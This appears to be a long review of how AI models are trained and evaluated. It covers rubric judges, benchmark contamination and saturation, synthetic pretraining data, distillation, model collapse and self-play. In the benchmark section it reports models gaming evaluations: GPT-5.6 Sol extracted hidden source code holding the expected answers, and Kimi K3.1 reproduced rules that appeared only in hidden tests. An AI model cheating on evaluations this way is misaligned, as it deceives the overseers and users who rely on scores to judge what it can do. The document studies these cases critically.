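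Rezaei and colleagues' method also increased false claims, but by less than GRPO did. In an audit of a language model's medical responses, GRPO raised the average number of claims per response from 15.8 to 38.4 and the share that were false from 30.5% to 45.1%. Their method raised these figures to 25.8 and 35.1%. That works out to about five false claims per response before training, 17 after GRPO and nine after their method. The copy of the model that guides the training is given the same incomplete rubric, so it too may favour long lists of relevant points.

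Other researchers try to complete the rubric by revising it during training. They compare pairs of the model's current responses and turn the differences into new criteria, which can catch faults that nobody expected at the start. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step, along with adding criteria for specific faults and giving them more weight. Adding criteria about faults may not be enough if they are vague. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing all such criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, perhaps because the model that wrote them had failed to anticipate the important mistakes.

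### What human experts have confirmed

Human experts have mostly checked the criteria and the judges, while the comparisons of open-ended answers described here relied on model judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each field. On a 100-point scale that weights passes and failures equally, the panel's members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

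These results confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker training judge, but they don't show that the panel is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. The experts also graded responses from older GPT-4 models, not the long responses that RL produced. They judged each criterion separately, so their decisions can't show whether the rubrics left out something important.

Five of the six experimental papers discussed here come largely from Scale AI, a company that sells training data, and several use the same questions and judges. Together they therefore provide less independent evidence than six unrelated papers would. A more convincing test would have doctors compare answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer.

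## When does an evaluation make a model better, and when does it only raise the score?

An evaluation is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the results, and a benchmark is an evaluation that many developers use to compare their models. Testing a model doesn't change its weights. The model gets better only when developers act on the score, and some ways of doing so raise the score much more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

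### How test results get into training

Developers use evaluations to find what to fix. If a model handles short office tasks but loses track after dozens of tool calls, they can build or buy more long tasks to train on. Scale's *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, a sales catalogue, lists datasets that each target a measurable weakness, with tasks that the leading models still fail.

They also use scores to choose among training recipes, as Khatri and colleagues did for RL, and among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

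The most direct way for developers to raise a score is to train on the benchmark's tasks or close copies of them. The RL environments that vendors sell can also serve as benchmarks, though an employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Scale sells training sets called Terminal Bench and SWEAP Pro, and another for "hillclimbing" (raising the score step by step) on its own benchmark of freelance work. It says it keeps this data separate from its test sets, which should prevent leaks, but customers may still be training on tasks very similar to those in the test.

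### The luck in a winning checkpoint

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 200 problems, and each checkpoint can solve 60% of such problems. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top checkpoint will score about 66.5%. The developer can report a gain of 6.5 points even though no checkpoint is better than any other.

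Real checkpoints do differ. If the standard deviation of their true success rates is 2 points, the standard deviation of their scores will be √(2² + 3.5²), or about 4 points, and the winner will score about 7.5 points above the average. Real differences account for only a quarter of the variance in scores (4/16), so the winner is on average 1.9 points better than a typical checkpoint. The other 5.6 points are luck and will disappear on a new test. With 2,000 problems, the winner would score only 4.3 points above the average, but 3.3 of those points would be real, so a larger test yields a better checkpoint and a less inflated score.

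The calculation treats the checkpoints' errors as independent. In practice, checkpoints tend to fail the same problems, which makes the inflation smaller. A developer can avoid the inflation altogether by choosing the best checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

### Leaks, near copies and real gains

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) separates two other ways to raise a score. In "benchleaking", a benchmark's own items get into the training data. In "benchmaxxing", developers train on similar tasks, or tune the model to what the grader rewards, without using the items themselves. Different tests tell these apart from a real improvement:

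| Test | Leaked items | Training on similar tasks | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or newly written problems of the same kind | Score falls | Score may hold | Score holds |
| Familiar problems with changed wording or requirements | Score usually falls | Score often falls | Score holds |
| Letting the model write on past its answer | May write out other test items | Does not | Does not |

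*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways a model can score well without the ability being tested, and keeping the test items private prevents only one of them. A medical benchmark may draw on published case reports that the model has read. A forecasting question may concern an event that happened before the model was trained. New problems may follow an old template, and an agent may find the answers online or in its files during the test. To check for familiar templates, the paper recommends choosing a set of harmless changes in advance, such as new names and numbers, and reporting scores with and without them.

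Training on tasks similar to those in an evaluation is hard to distinguish from real improvement. A model that has practised on thousands of GitHub bugs does get better at fixing them. Its score is misleading only if people take it as evidence of broader ability.

### What leaks are worth

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The second, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the six benchmarks in full, averaged 53.3%, though it scored only 40.0% on AIME 2025 after seeing each problem three times. The third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Training on the benchmarks therefore raised the average by more than half as much as the extra clean data did, with about 1% as many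 examples.

Base models can contain leaked test items too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four of them by giving each a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it continue writing. It counted only test items that were not in the prompt and that the model wrote out in full, with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also copied a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

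This is very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on the tests, but weaker evidence of how much that helped. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last, but it also took away credit for problems ERNIE could have solved unaided. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the problems had not leaked, so it must have solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The true effect may be larger than those six points, since ERNIE may also have trained on problems it didn't write out, so new problems would be a better test.

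### Scores on new and altered problems

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares three models' scores on competition problems from before and after their knowledge cutoffs. All three scored higher on the older problems, by 1.01 marks (reported as 14.4%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.44 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1. However, only 29 problems were new to all three models, and the newer competitions may have been harder.

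The coding benchmark MaxxBench alters tasks from DeepSWE, which according to Epoch AI consists of 113 tasks written from scratch to limit leaks. The changes can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares scores on the original and altered versions of 89 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Such drops would be expected if the models had trained on very similar tasks, but also if the altered tasks were harder. Testing a model from before DeepSWE's release on both versions would help separate these explanations, because familiarity with the tasks could not explain a drop in its score.

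Kimi K3.1 also stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found this in 23% of its attempts and in none by its predecessor, Kimi K3. In a smaller replication, an automated judge found such rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. Some of these rules might be good guesses, such as the vocal ranges for a four-part chorale. But K3.1 also kept applying an old rule after the auditors had changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as guesswork.

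### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned bug reports from 12 Python projects into repair tasks with hidden tests. Many of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks and in August 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark in model announcements. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

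OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features missing from the description. If nobody could fairly pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

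GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, it recalled the project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes. These examples prove that the models had seen the material, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

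OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the top pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken.

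If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 14.4%. Some of the broken tasks it passed had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, but weak tests were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks by the first count and 9.4% by the second. The model probably passed others by guessing or remembering what the tests checked for.

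OpenAI competes on the leaderboards it audited, so outside checks are valuable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels that benchmark "Flawed".

### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. Its score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tests OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026 with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score at any effort setting was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, its best score was 99.9%. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

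The same two features had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move.

Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, while its higher score, 99.9%, is a better guide to what a customer would get with OpenAI's own settings. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, a rise of 55 points between models. Changing the harness added another 37 points without any training.

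How an evaluation scores cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. If the attempts with cheating are excluded, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

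The lowest figure assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the highest assumes that it would have passed them all. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### When aiming at a test is worthwhile

A good evaluation can still lead to real improvement. OpenAI investigated its ARC-AGI-3 settings because Sol's score was puzzlingly low, which led it to advise customers to retain the model's reasoning in their own software.

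The more ambitious hope is that a good measure of useful work will direct effort towards that work. OpenAI's GDPval is an attempt at such a measure. According to OpenAI's February audit, professionals write its tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. So a model can't pass by satisfying a narrow unit test, and a developer who trains it to do better on such tasks is at least aiming at something people want.

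This is a sensible argument, but reviewers are expensive and polished work may impress them more than it should. A proper test would need two similar models, only one of them developed with access to GDPval scores. Other professionals could then compare the models on work that GDPval doesn't cover.

### How long a benchmark lasts

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7% for Astra within two model releases. When it launched Astra, OpenAI also claimed 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench.

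Differences between benchmark scores near the top of the scale are hard to interpret. On 500 tasks, a score of 95% has a standard error of about one point, so a one-point lead means little. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to leak, which leaves most of the useful information in the hardest ones. But the items that look hardest also include broken tasks, which models fail however capable they are. More than half of the tasks that o3 often failed in SWE-bench Verified were flawed.

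Newer benchmarks leave more room for scores to rise. The best model solved 41.2% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, which involve changes to 11.4 files on average. Reviewers also removed tests that were too narrow or too broad. But a benchmark with low initial scores may not stay difficult for long. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Angulo and colleagues also propose attaching a record to each score, because a benchmark's designers can't know whether an agent will look up the answers in a later run. Only 13% of the documents they examined reported how much effort testers had put into getting the model to perform its best, though the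 people classifying the documents disagreed often enough that this figure is rough.

Once a benchmark's scores no longer mean much, developers lose little by training on it, and its repositories and repaired tests still make good RL tasks.

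## What does synthetic text add that the original data lacked?

When a model rewrites a web page, any fact in the new version comes from the original page or the model's own training, except for lucky guesses. Yet models often improve when developers replace some of the web text in the training data with rewritten text. This is possible because a model learns only some of what its training text contains, and it may learn more from a different version of the same text.

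Take an invented passage:

> The Harwick Canal opened in 1794 and carried coal from the Dunmoor pits to the port of Sele. A railway took over the coal trade in 1851. The canal company closed six years later.

### Why a rewritten passage can teach more

After one reading of a passage that says the Harwick Canal opened in 1794, a model is slightly more likely to write "1794" after "The Harwick Canal opened in", but it may still fail when asked which canal opened in 1794. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) cites evidence that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" struggle with "B is A", and that a model may need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. Rewording the passage ten times gives the model ten different contexts for the same date.

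Rewriting can also spell out conclusions that the passage leaves to the reader. The company closed in 1857, and the canal carried coal for 57 years. A model trained on the original would have to recall two numbers and do the arithmetic whenever somebody asked. The generator, the model that writes the synthetic text, can do the arithmetic once, so the student only has to learn the result.

Synthetic text can also present information in a format closer to how people use a model, such as a question followed by its answer instead of a paragraph of local history. This helps users, but it also raises scores on benchmarks that use the same format, so those scores can overstate the student's knowledge.

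The generator may add facts from its own training, for instance that railways put many other canals out of business. This is a form of distillation, and it helps only if the student hasn't already learned them. The generator may also add mistakes, such as a wrong closing date for the canal. A checker that compares each new version with the source can remove some of these mistakes, so the student trains on more accurate text than the generator usually produces.

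### What each method makes of the passage

| Method | What the generator starts from | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing as an encyclopedia entry | The passage | "The Harwick Canal was a waterway that carried coal from Dunmoor to Sele between 1794 and 1851." |
| Rephrasing as a mathematics problem | The passage | "A canal carried coal from 1794 to 1851. For how many years? 1851 − 1794 = 57." |
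| Textbook-style generation | The keyword "canal" and an intended audience | A school chapter on why railways replaced canals, with exercises and no mention of Harwick |
| Linking entities | The passage and the pair "Dunmoor pits" and "railway" | "The Dunmoor pits sent their coal by water until 1851, when the railway took over the trade." |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | The passage, after training on pairs of related documents | A newspaper feature about a river port that declined once the trains came |

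Rephrasing is the simplest method. A developer prompts a model to rewrite each web page in a chosen style and usually mixes the results with original pages. For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI prompted a model to rewrite text in different styles and from different perspectives. It split long documents into segments, rewrote each one with the earlier text as context, rejoined them and checked that the meaning still matched the source. It also turned mathematical documents into learning notes and translated others into English.

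Microsoft's Phi models made textbook-style generation famous in 2023. Their developers varied the topic and intended audience to get diverse lessons and coding exercises, but didn't publish the data or the prompts. In this method, the generator has no source document to follow, so most of the facts come from what it learned in training. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the later Phi-4 argued that such text particularly improves reasoning, but acknowledged that it can leave a model with a weaker grasp of facts.

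### How much rephrasing adds

Moonshot tested rephrasing by training an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and then asking it short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewritten versions.

Variety accounts for only 1.6 of the 5.2 points gained, although it is the usual explanation for results like this. The other 3.6 points came from repeating a single rewritten version ten times, which is no more varied than repeating the original ten times. Clearer wording or knowledge from the rewriting model probably explains that part. Moonshot used the method cautiously in the final training run, rephrasing each collection at most twice.

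Kang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words in text it hasn't seen. For a model of fixed size, they fitted the curve

L(D) = B/D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens, B and β set how quickly the loss falls, and E is the loss that would remain however much data there was.

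Rephrased text alone did no better than ordinary web text. But at the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with five to ten times fewer tokens. The speed-up depends on the budget because the fitted curves also gave the mixture a lower E, the loss at which a curve levels off. With enough training, the mixture should therefore reach a loss that web text alone never would, though this extrapolates the curves far beyond the data.

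The web text in this experiment was unfiltered, which makes the speed-up look better than it would in practice. Developers already filter their web pages, which gives them some of the benefit of rewriting messy pages in clear English. Textbook-style text did worse than rephrasing. On its own, it gave a notably higher loss than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks was also worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but its advantage seemed to shrink for larger models.

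Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used filtered web text and measured benchmark scores instead of loss. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. High-quality pages from FineWeb, a public web dataset, gave an average of 11.8, and DCLM, the best ordinary dataset they tried, gave 13.8. Asking a generator to restate the FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia and mixing the results with the originals gave 13.1, which is worse than simply using DCLM. Changing the structure of the text worked better:

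| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |

Repeating a sample of the runs with different random seeds changed the scores by less than half a point, so the order of closely ranked formats means little, but the gain over the original FineWeb pages is real. It is less clear what that gain consists of. With the best generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over DCLM, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. Each rewritten table comes with a question and its answer, which is close to the SQuAD task. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the table format scored lower than DCLM, at 7.7 against 9.3. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better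 data with data that looks like the benchmark.

They also checked for leaked test items and found slightly fewer matching documents in the rewritten text than in the original pages. This is only mildly reassuring, because the check looks for matching runs of words and can miss test items that have been rephrased.

Some of the loss in common sense may come from what rewriting leaves out. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), turning web pages into encyclopedia articles cut their average length from 1,243 tokens to 708, although a limit on the generator's output explains part of that. Casual remarks about how people behave are probably among the first things cut. These omissions would also explain why adding original pages back improved every format that Niklaus and colleagues tested.

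### Poor pages, small generators and the right mixture

Rephrasing may be most valuable for pages that developers would otherwise throw away. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on low-quality FineWeb pages scored an average of 8.8. Training on an equal mix of rewritten versions of those pages and high-quality pages raised the score to 13.0, compared with 11.8 for high-quality pages alone. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result in German. The developers rewrote 84 billion tokens of text that a filter had marked as poor, and models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on better original text.

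Rewriting poor web text could delay when human text runs out. In their central estimate, Villalobos and colleagues counted only about a fifth of web text as good enough to train on. If rewriting made all the rest equally useful, the stock of usable text would grow fivefold. The true increase is surely smaller, because many poor pages contain little worth learning, however they are worded.

A good generator doesn't have to be large. For a student with 6.2 billion parameters, Niklaus and colleagues got an average of 14.4 with a generator of 270 million parameters, 16.9 with 1 billion and 16.7 with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues likewise found that an 8-billion-parameter generator worked better than a 3-billion one, while a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. If most of the benefit came from the generator's own knowledge, the largest generators should have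 given the best results. Distillation could still play some part, because even the small generators had trained on far more text than their students. Neither comparison covered textbook-style generation, where a generator's knowledge ought to matter most.

Variety matters more than neatness in synthetic text. Every mathematics problem in a sample from a small Qwen model came with a complete solution, compared with 68% of those from SmolLM2, another small model. Yet student models learned more from SmolLM2's text. Of 10,000 texts by the Qwen model, 7,619 began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, so variety may not be the only reason.

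Kang and colleagues found that rephrased text worked best at about 30% of the training data, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80%. The difference probably comes from how they measured success. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts text that people wrote, which favours training on such text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks full of questions, which favour training on text that has been turned into questions. A developer would therefore have to choose the ratio based on which abilities matter.

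*It's All Training* (2026) describes an extreme case, SYNTH, which builds an entire training corpus from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. This lets developers control which facts the model memorises, with some loss of breadth. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on a SYNTH dataset alone, it averaged only 10.0.

### Teaching a model a small library

Rephrasing is less effective when the source is tiny. Yang, Band and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, so that it could answer multiple-choice questions about them without seeing the text. The model scored 39.5% before this training, and training on the original text lowered its score. Training on repeated paraphrases helped, but each new batch soon helped less.

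The paper's method, EntiGraph, makes the generator write about different things. A model first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and explains how they are related. A document with 30 such items gives the generator 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to write about. EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on this synthetic text raised the score to 56.2%. Each tenfold increase in synthetic text added roughly the same number of points.

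Yang, Band and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the documents directly state each possible relation between V entities with probability λ/V, and that a student memorises only the relations it reads. The generator can connect two entities whenever a chain of stated relations leads from one to the other. As it writes more, the share of relations the student knows rises towards roughly

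(1 − ρ)², where ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)).

Here ρ is the probability that a chain starting from a random entity soon dies out. With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the documents state 0.2% of the possible relations. Solving the equation gives ρ ≈ 0.20, so about 63% of the relations follow from the documents. The student can therefore learn about 300 times as many relations as the documents state, although the generator has added no outside facts. The other 37% don't follow from the documents, so synthetic text can't supply them.

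Real knowledge is messier than this, since many relations don't combine into a useful conclusion. When the documents are at hand, looking up relevant passages also gives most of the benefit with less compute. The Llama model without EntiGraph training scored 60.4% with lookup, more than the EntiGraph-trained model scored without it. Combining EntiGraph training with lookup gave 62.6%.

### Pretraining text without a stronger teacher

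GPT-4 Turbo wrote the EntiGraph text, so some of the gain could come from distillation. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rule this out by using no outside model to write the text. They first pretrain a model in the usual way, then search its training data for pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. Next they train the model to write the second document of each pair from the first. Finally, they give it documents from the original collection and add what it writes to the training data.

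Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it makes little use of what they have in common. The new step teaches the model that one idea can appear as a paper, a tutorial or a piece of code. A synthetic document therefore often has a new subject or genre and shares only a theme with its source, so nothing in the source supports its specific facts.

In the largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens but had only 50 billion tokens of original text. Adding synthetic documents consistently worked better than repeating the original text 20 times. It also produced a significant part of the improvement gained from using 20 times as much original text. This is the best evidence here that synthetic text can help without a stronger teacher. However, the comparison matched the number of training tokens and did not count the compute needed to write the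 synthetic documents.

### Repeating the original text

Synthetic text is worth generating only if it works better than repeating the original data, which needs no preparation and can't introduce errors. According to a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, summarised by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text. Further passes still help, but their benefit falls rapidly after about 40. A developer who needs only four times as much text therefore has little reason to generate any.

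Better training methods can make repetition more useful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* studies training with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited compute. It combines repetition with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, and with ensembling, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. The paper estimates that the best possible result of this recipe would match that of the standard recipe with 5.17 times as much data.

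Running many models would take a lot of compute for users, so the ensemble is then used to train a single student model an eighth of its size, which keeps 83% of the benefit of ensembling. *q0* (2026) also tries to reduce the compute needed for training, by building the ensemble from snapshots of one training run.

Neither Moonshot's test nor the bootstrapped pretraining experiment compared synthetic text with an ensemble of this kind, so their gains over plain repetition may overstate how much synthetic text helps a developer with compute to spare. Developers could also combine the two approaches by training an ensemble on synthetic text.

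### Learning from a stronger model

Developers use distillation in two main ways. If they have access to the teacher's token probabilities, they train the student to match them, so it learns which other words would have been reasonable at each point. Otherwise, they train the student on the teacher's answers with SFT. For a reasoning model, those answers can include the reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer.

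A reasoning trace gives the student far more guidance than a pass-or-fail reward because it shows a complete route to the answer, even one the student would almost never have tried. This may be why distillation, unlike RL, let models solve more problems when Yue and colleagues gave them many attempts at each one.

Training on a teacher model's text brings fast but limited gains. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which such text was up to seven times more effective than real data, and another study in which the student model's improvement soon levelled off at about the teacher's performance. Once the student predicts the teacher's answers well, training on more of them adds little.

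A student model can still outperform its teacher if another source adds information, such as a checker that keeps only the teacher's correct solutions. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 30% of attempts. In eight independent attempts, it will solve the problem at least once 94% of the time. A student trained only on the correct solutions may then succeed more often in a single attempt than the teacher does.

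Source documents can also supply information that a model lacks. GPT-4 scored 51.3% on questions about the 265 articles when it couldn't see them, and 86.1% when it could read the relevant article. A much smaller Llama model trained on EntiGraph text scored 56.2%. It outscored GPT-4's 51.3% only because its training text contained information from the articles.

Several teachers can also produce a student that is better overall than any of them, as with DeepSeek's merged experts, but the teachers have to be trained first. The best model has no stronger teacher to copy. Distillation alone can bring other models up to the frontier or make frontier abilities cheaper to run, but it can't advance the frontier. It may help indirectly, because a cheaper model can produce more rollouts for the same money.

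A developer with enough human text and compute can also build a strong reasoning model without synthetic pretraining text or an outside teacher. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, from which the developers tried to remove anything written by AI. The model had seen no reasoning traces before RL began, but after RL it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro. Microsoft AI argues that abilities copied from another model are less robust and harder to build on during a long RL run. Its results don't test that claim, which would require training a second version with distillation.

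## Can a model keep improving on problems and answers it makes itself?

Developers at the frontier have no stronger model whose output they can train on, so they would benefit greatly if a model could improve by training on its own. The best-known risk is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of small language models, each on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

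### Why copies of copies lose variety

A much simpler model shows the same problem. Fit a normal distribution to 100 measurements, draw 100 new values from the fitted distribution, fit a new distribution to those values alone, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 99/100. After t fits, the expected variance is

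E[σₜ²] = 0.99ᵗ σ₀²,

where σ₀² is the original variance. After 100 rounds that is about 37% of the original. A typical run ends lower still, at about 13%, because a few runs that happen to stay wide pull up the average. The centre also drifts, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 times the original one, so the final distribution is usually both too narrow and in the wrong place.

Correcting the formula to divide by 99 instead of 100 keeps the average variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 36% of its original value in 100 rounds. This happens because each finite sample loses some information about the one before. If 1% of the items in a collection are of some rare kind, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn that they exist.

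### Keeping the original data

Developers don't normally throw away their old data when they generate more. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens if each generation trains on the original data plus everything generated since. In the example, the expected variance then falls in round k by a factor of only

1 − 1/(100k²).

The first fit loses 1% of the variance, the second 0.25% and the third 0.11%. The losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 98.4% of the original. Even a pool with just the original 100 values and the latest 100 settles at about 98.7%, so keeping the original data matters most. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for linear regression and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in small language models.

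A model that avoids collapse can still do worse than one trained on real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed for a regression problem that when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. Suppose 1% of the values used to estimate an average are synthetic and too high by one standard deviation. The estimate will be too high by 0.01 standard deviations, however much data there is. With 100 values this hardly matters, because the random error is ten times as large. With a million values the random error is only 0.001 standard deviations, so nearly all of the error comes from the synthetic data.

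Kang and colleagues' pretraining experiments also gave mixed results. Rephrased text helped, but too much textbook-style text did harm. The experiments tested only one generation, so they can't show what would happen after ten.

### Filtering with a checker

These calculations also assume that nobody filters the model's output. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. About 79% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the model learns to write solutions like those, its success rate might rise from 30% to 79% without any human answers.

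The effect of a second round of filtering depends on the checker's mistakes. If they are random, the share of correct solutions rises to 97%. If the checker always accepts the same kinds of wrong solution, the model has now learned to write them, so every solution passes and the share stays at 79%. A checker also can't bring back good solutions that the model no longer writes, so the original data still needs to be kept.

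Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A computer factoring the product of two primes just below a million by trial division may have to try about 78,000 primes, but it can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication. A model that can check answers better than it can produce them can keep its good attempts and learn from them. Once it can no longer tell its good attempts from its bad ones, further training on them only reinforces what it already does.

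For many questions, checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it. Someone who doesn't know when a canal opened can't check a proposed date without looking it up. One partial remedy is to ask the model several times and accept the most common answer. If the model is right 60% of the time and its mistakes vary, the most common answer will nearly always be right. If it is right 30% of the time but makes the same mistake 40% of the time, the most common answer will usually be that mistake, and training on it will make the mistake more frequent.

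### Absolute Zero, with Python as the checker

In self-play, a model generates its own practice problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming tasks and solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. The model writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. For example, if the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, the model may have to find a list that gives 1, 2, 3. Many lists would work, and the interpreter can check any of them by running the program.

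If the model succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task it wrote, it earns a reward of 1 − p for writing it. It earns nothing for a task that it always or never solves. This favours the hardest tasks that it can still sometimes solve.
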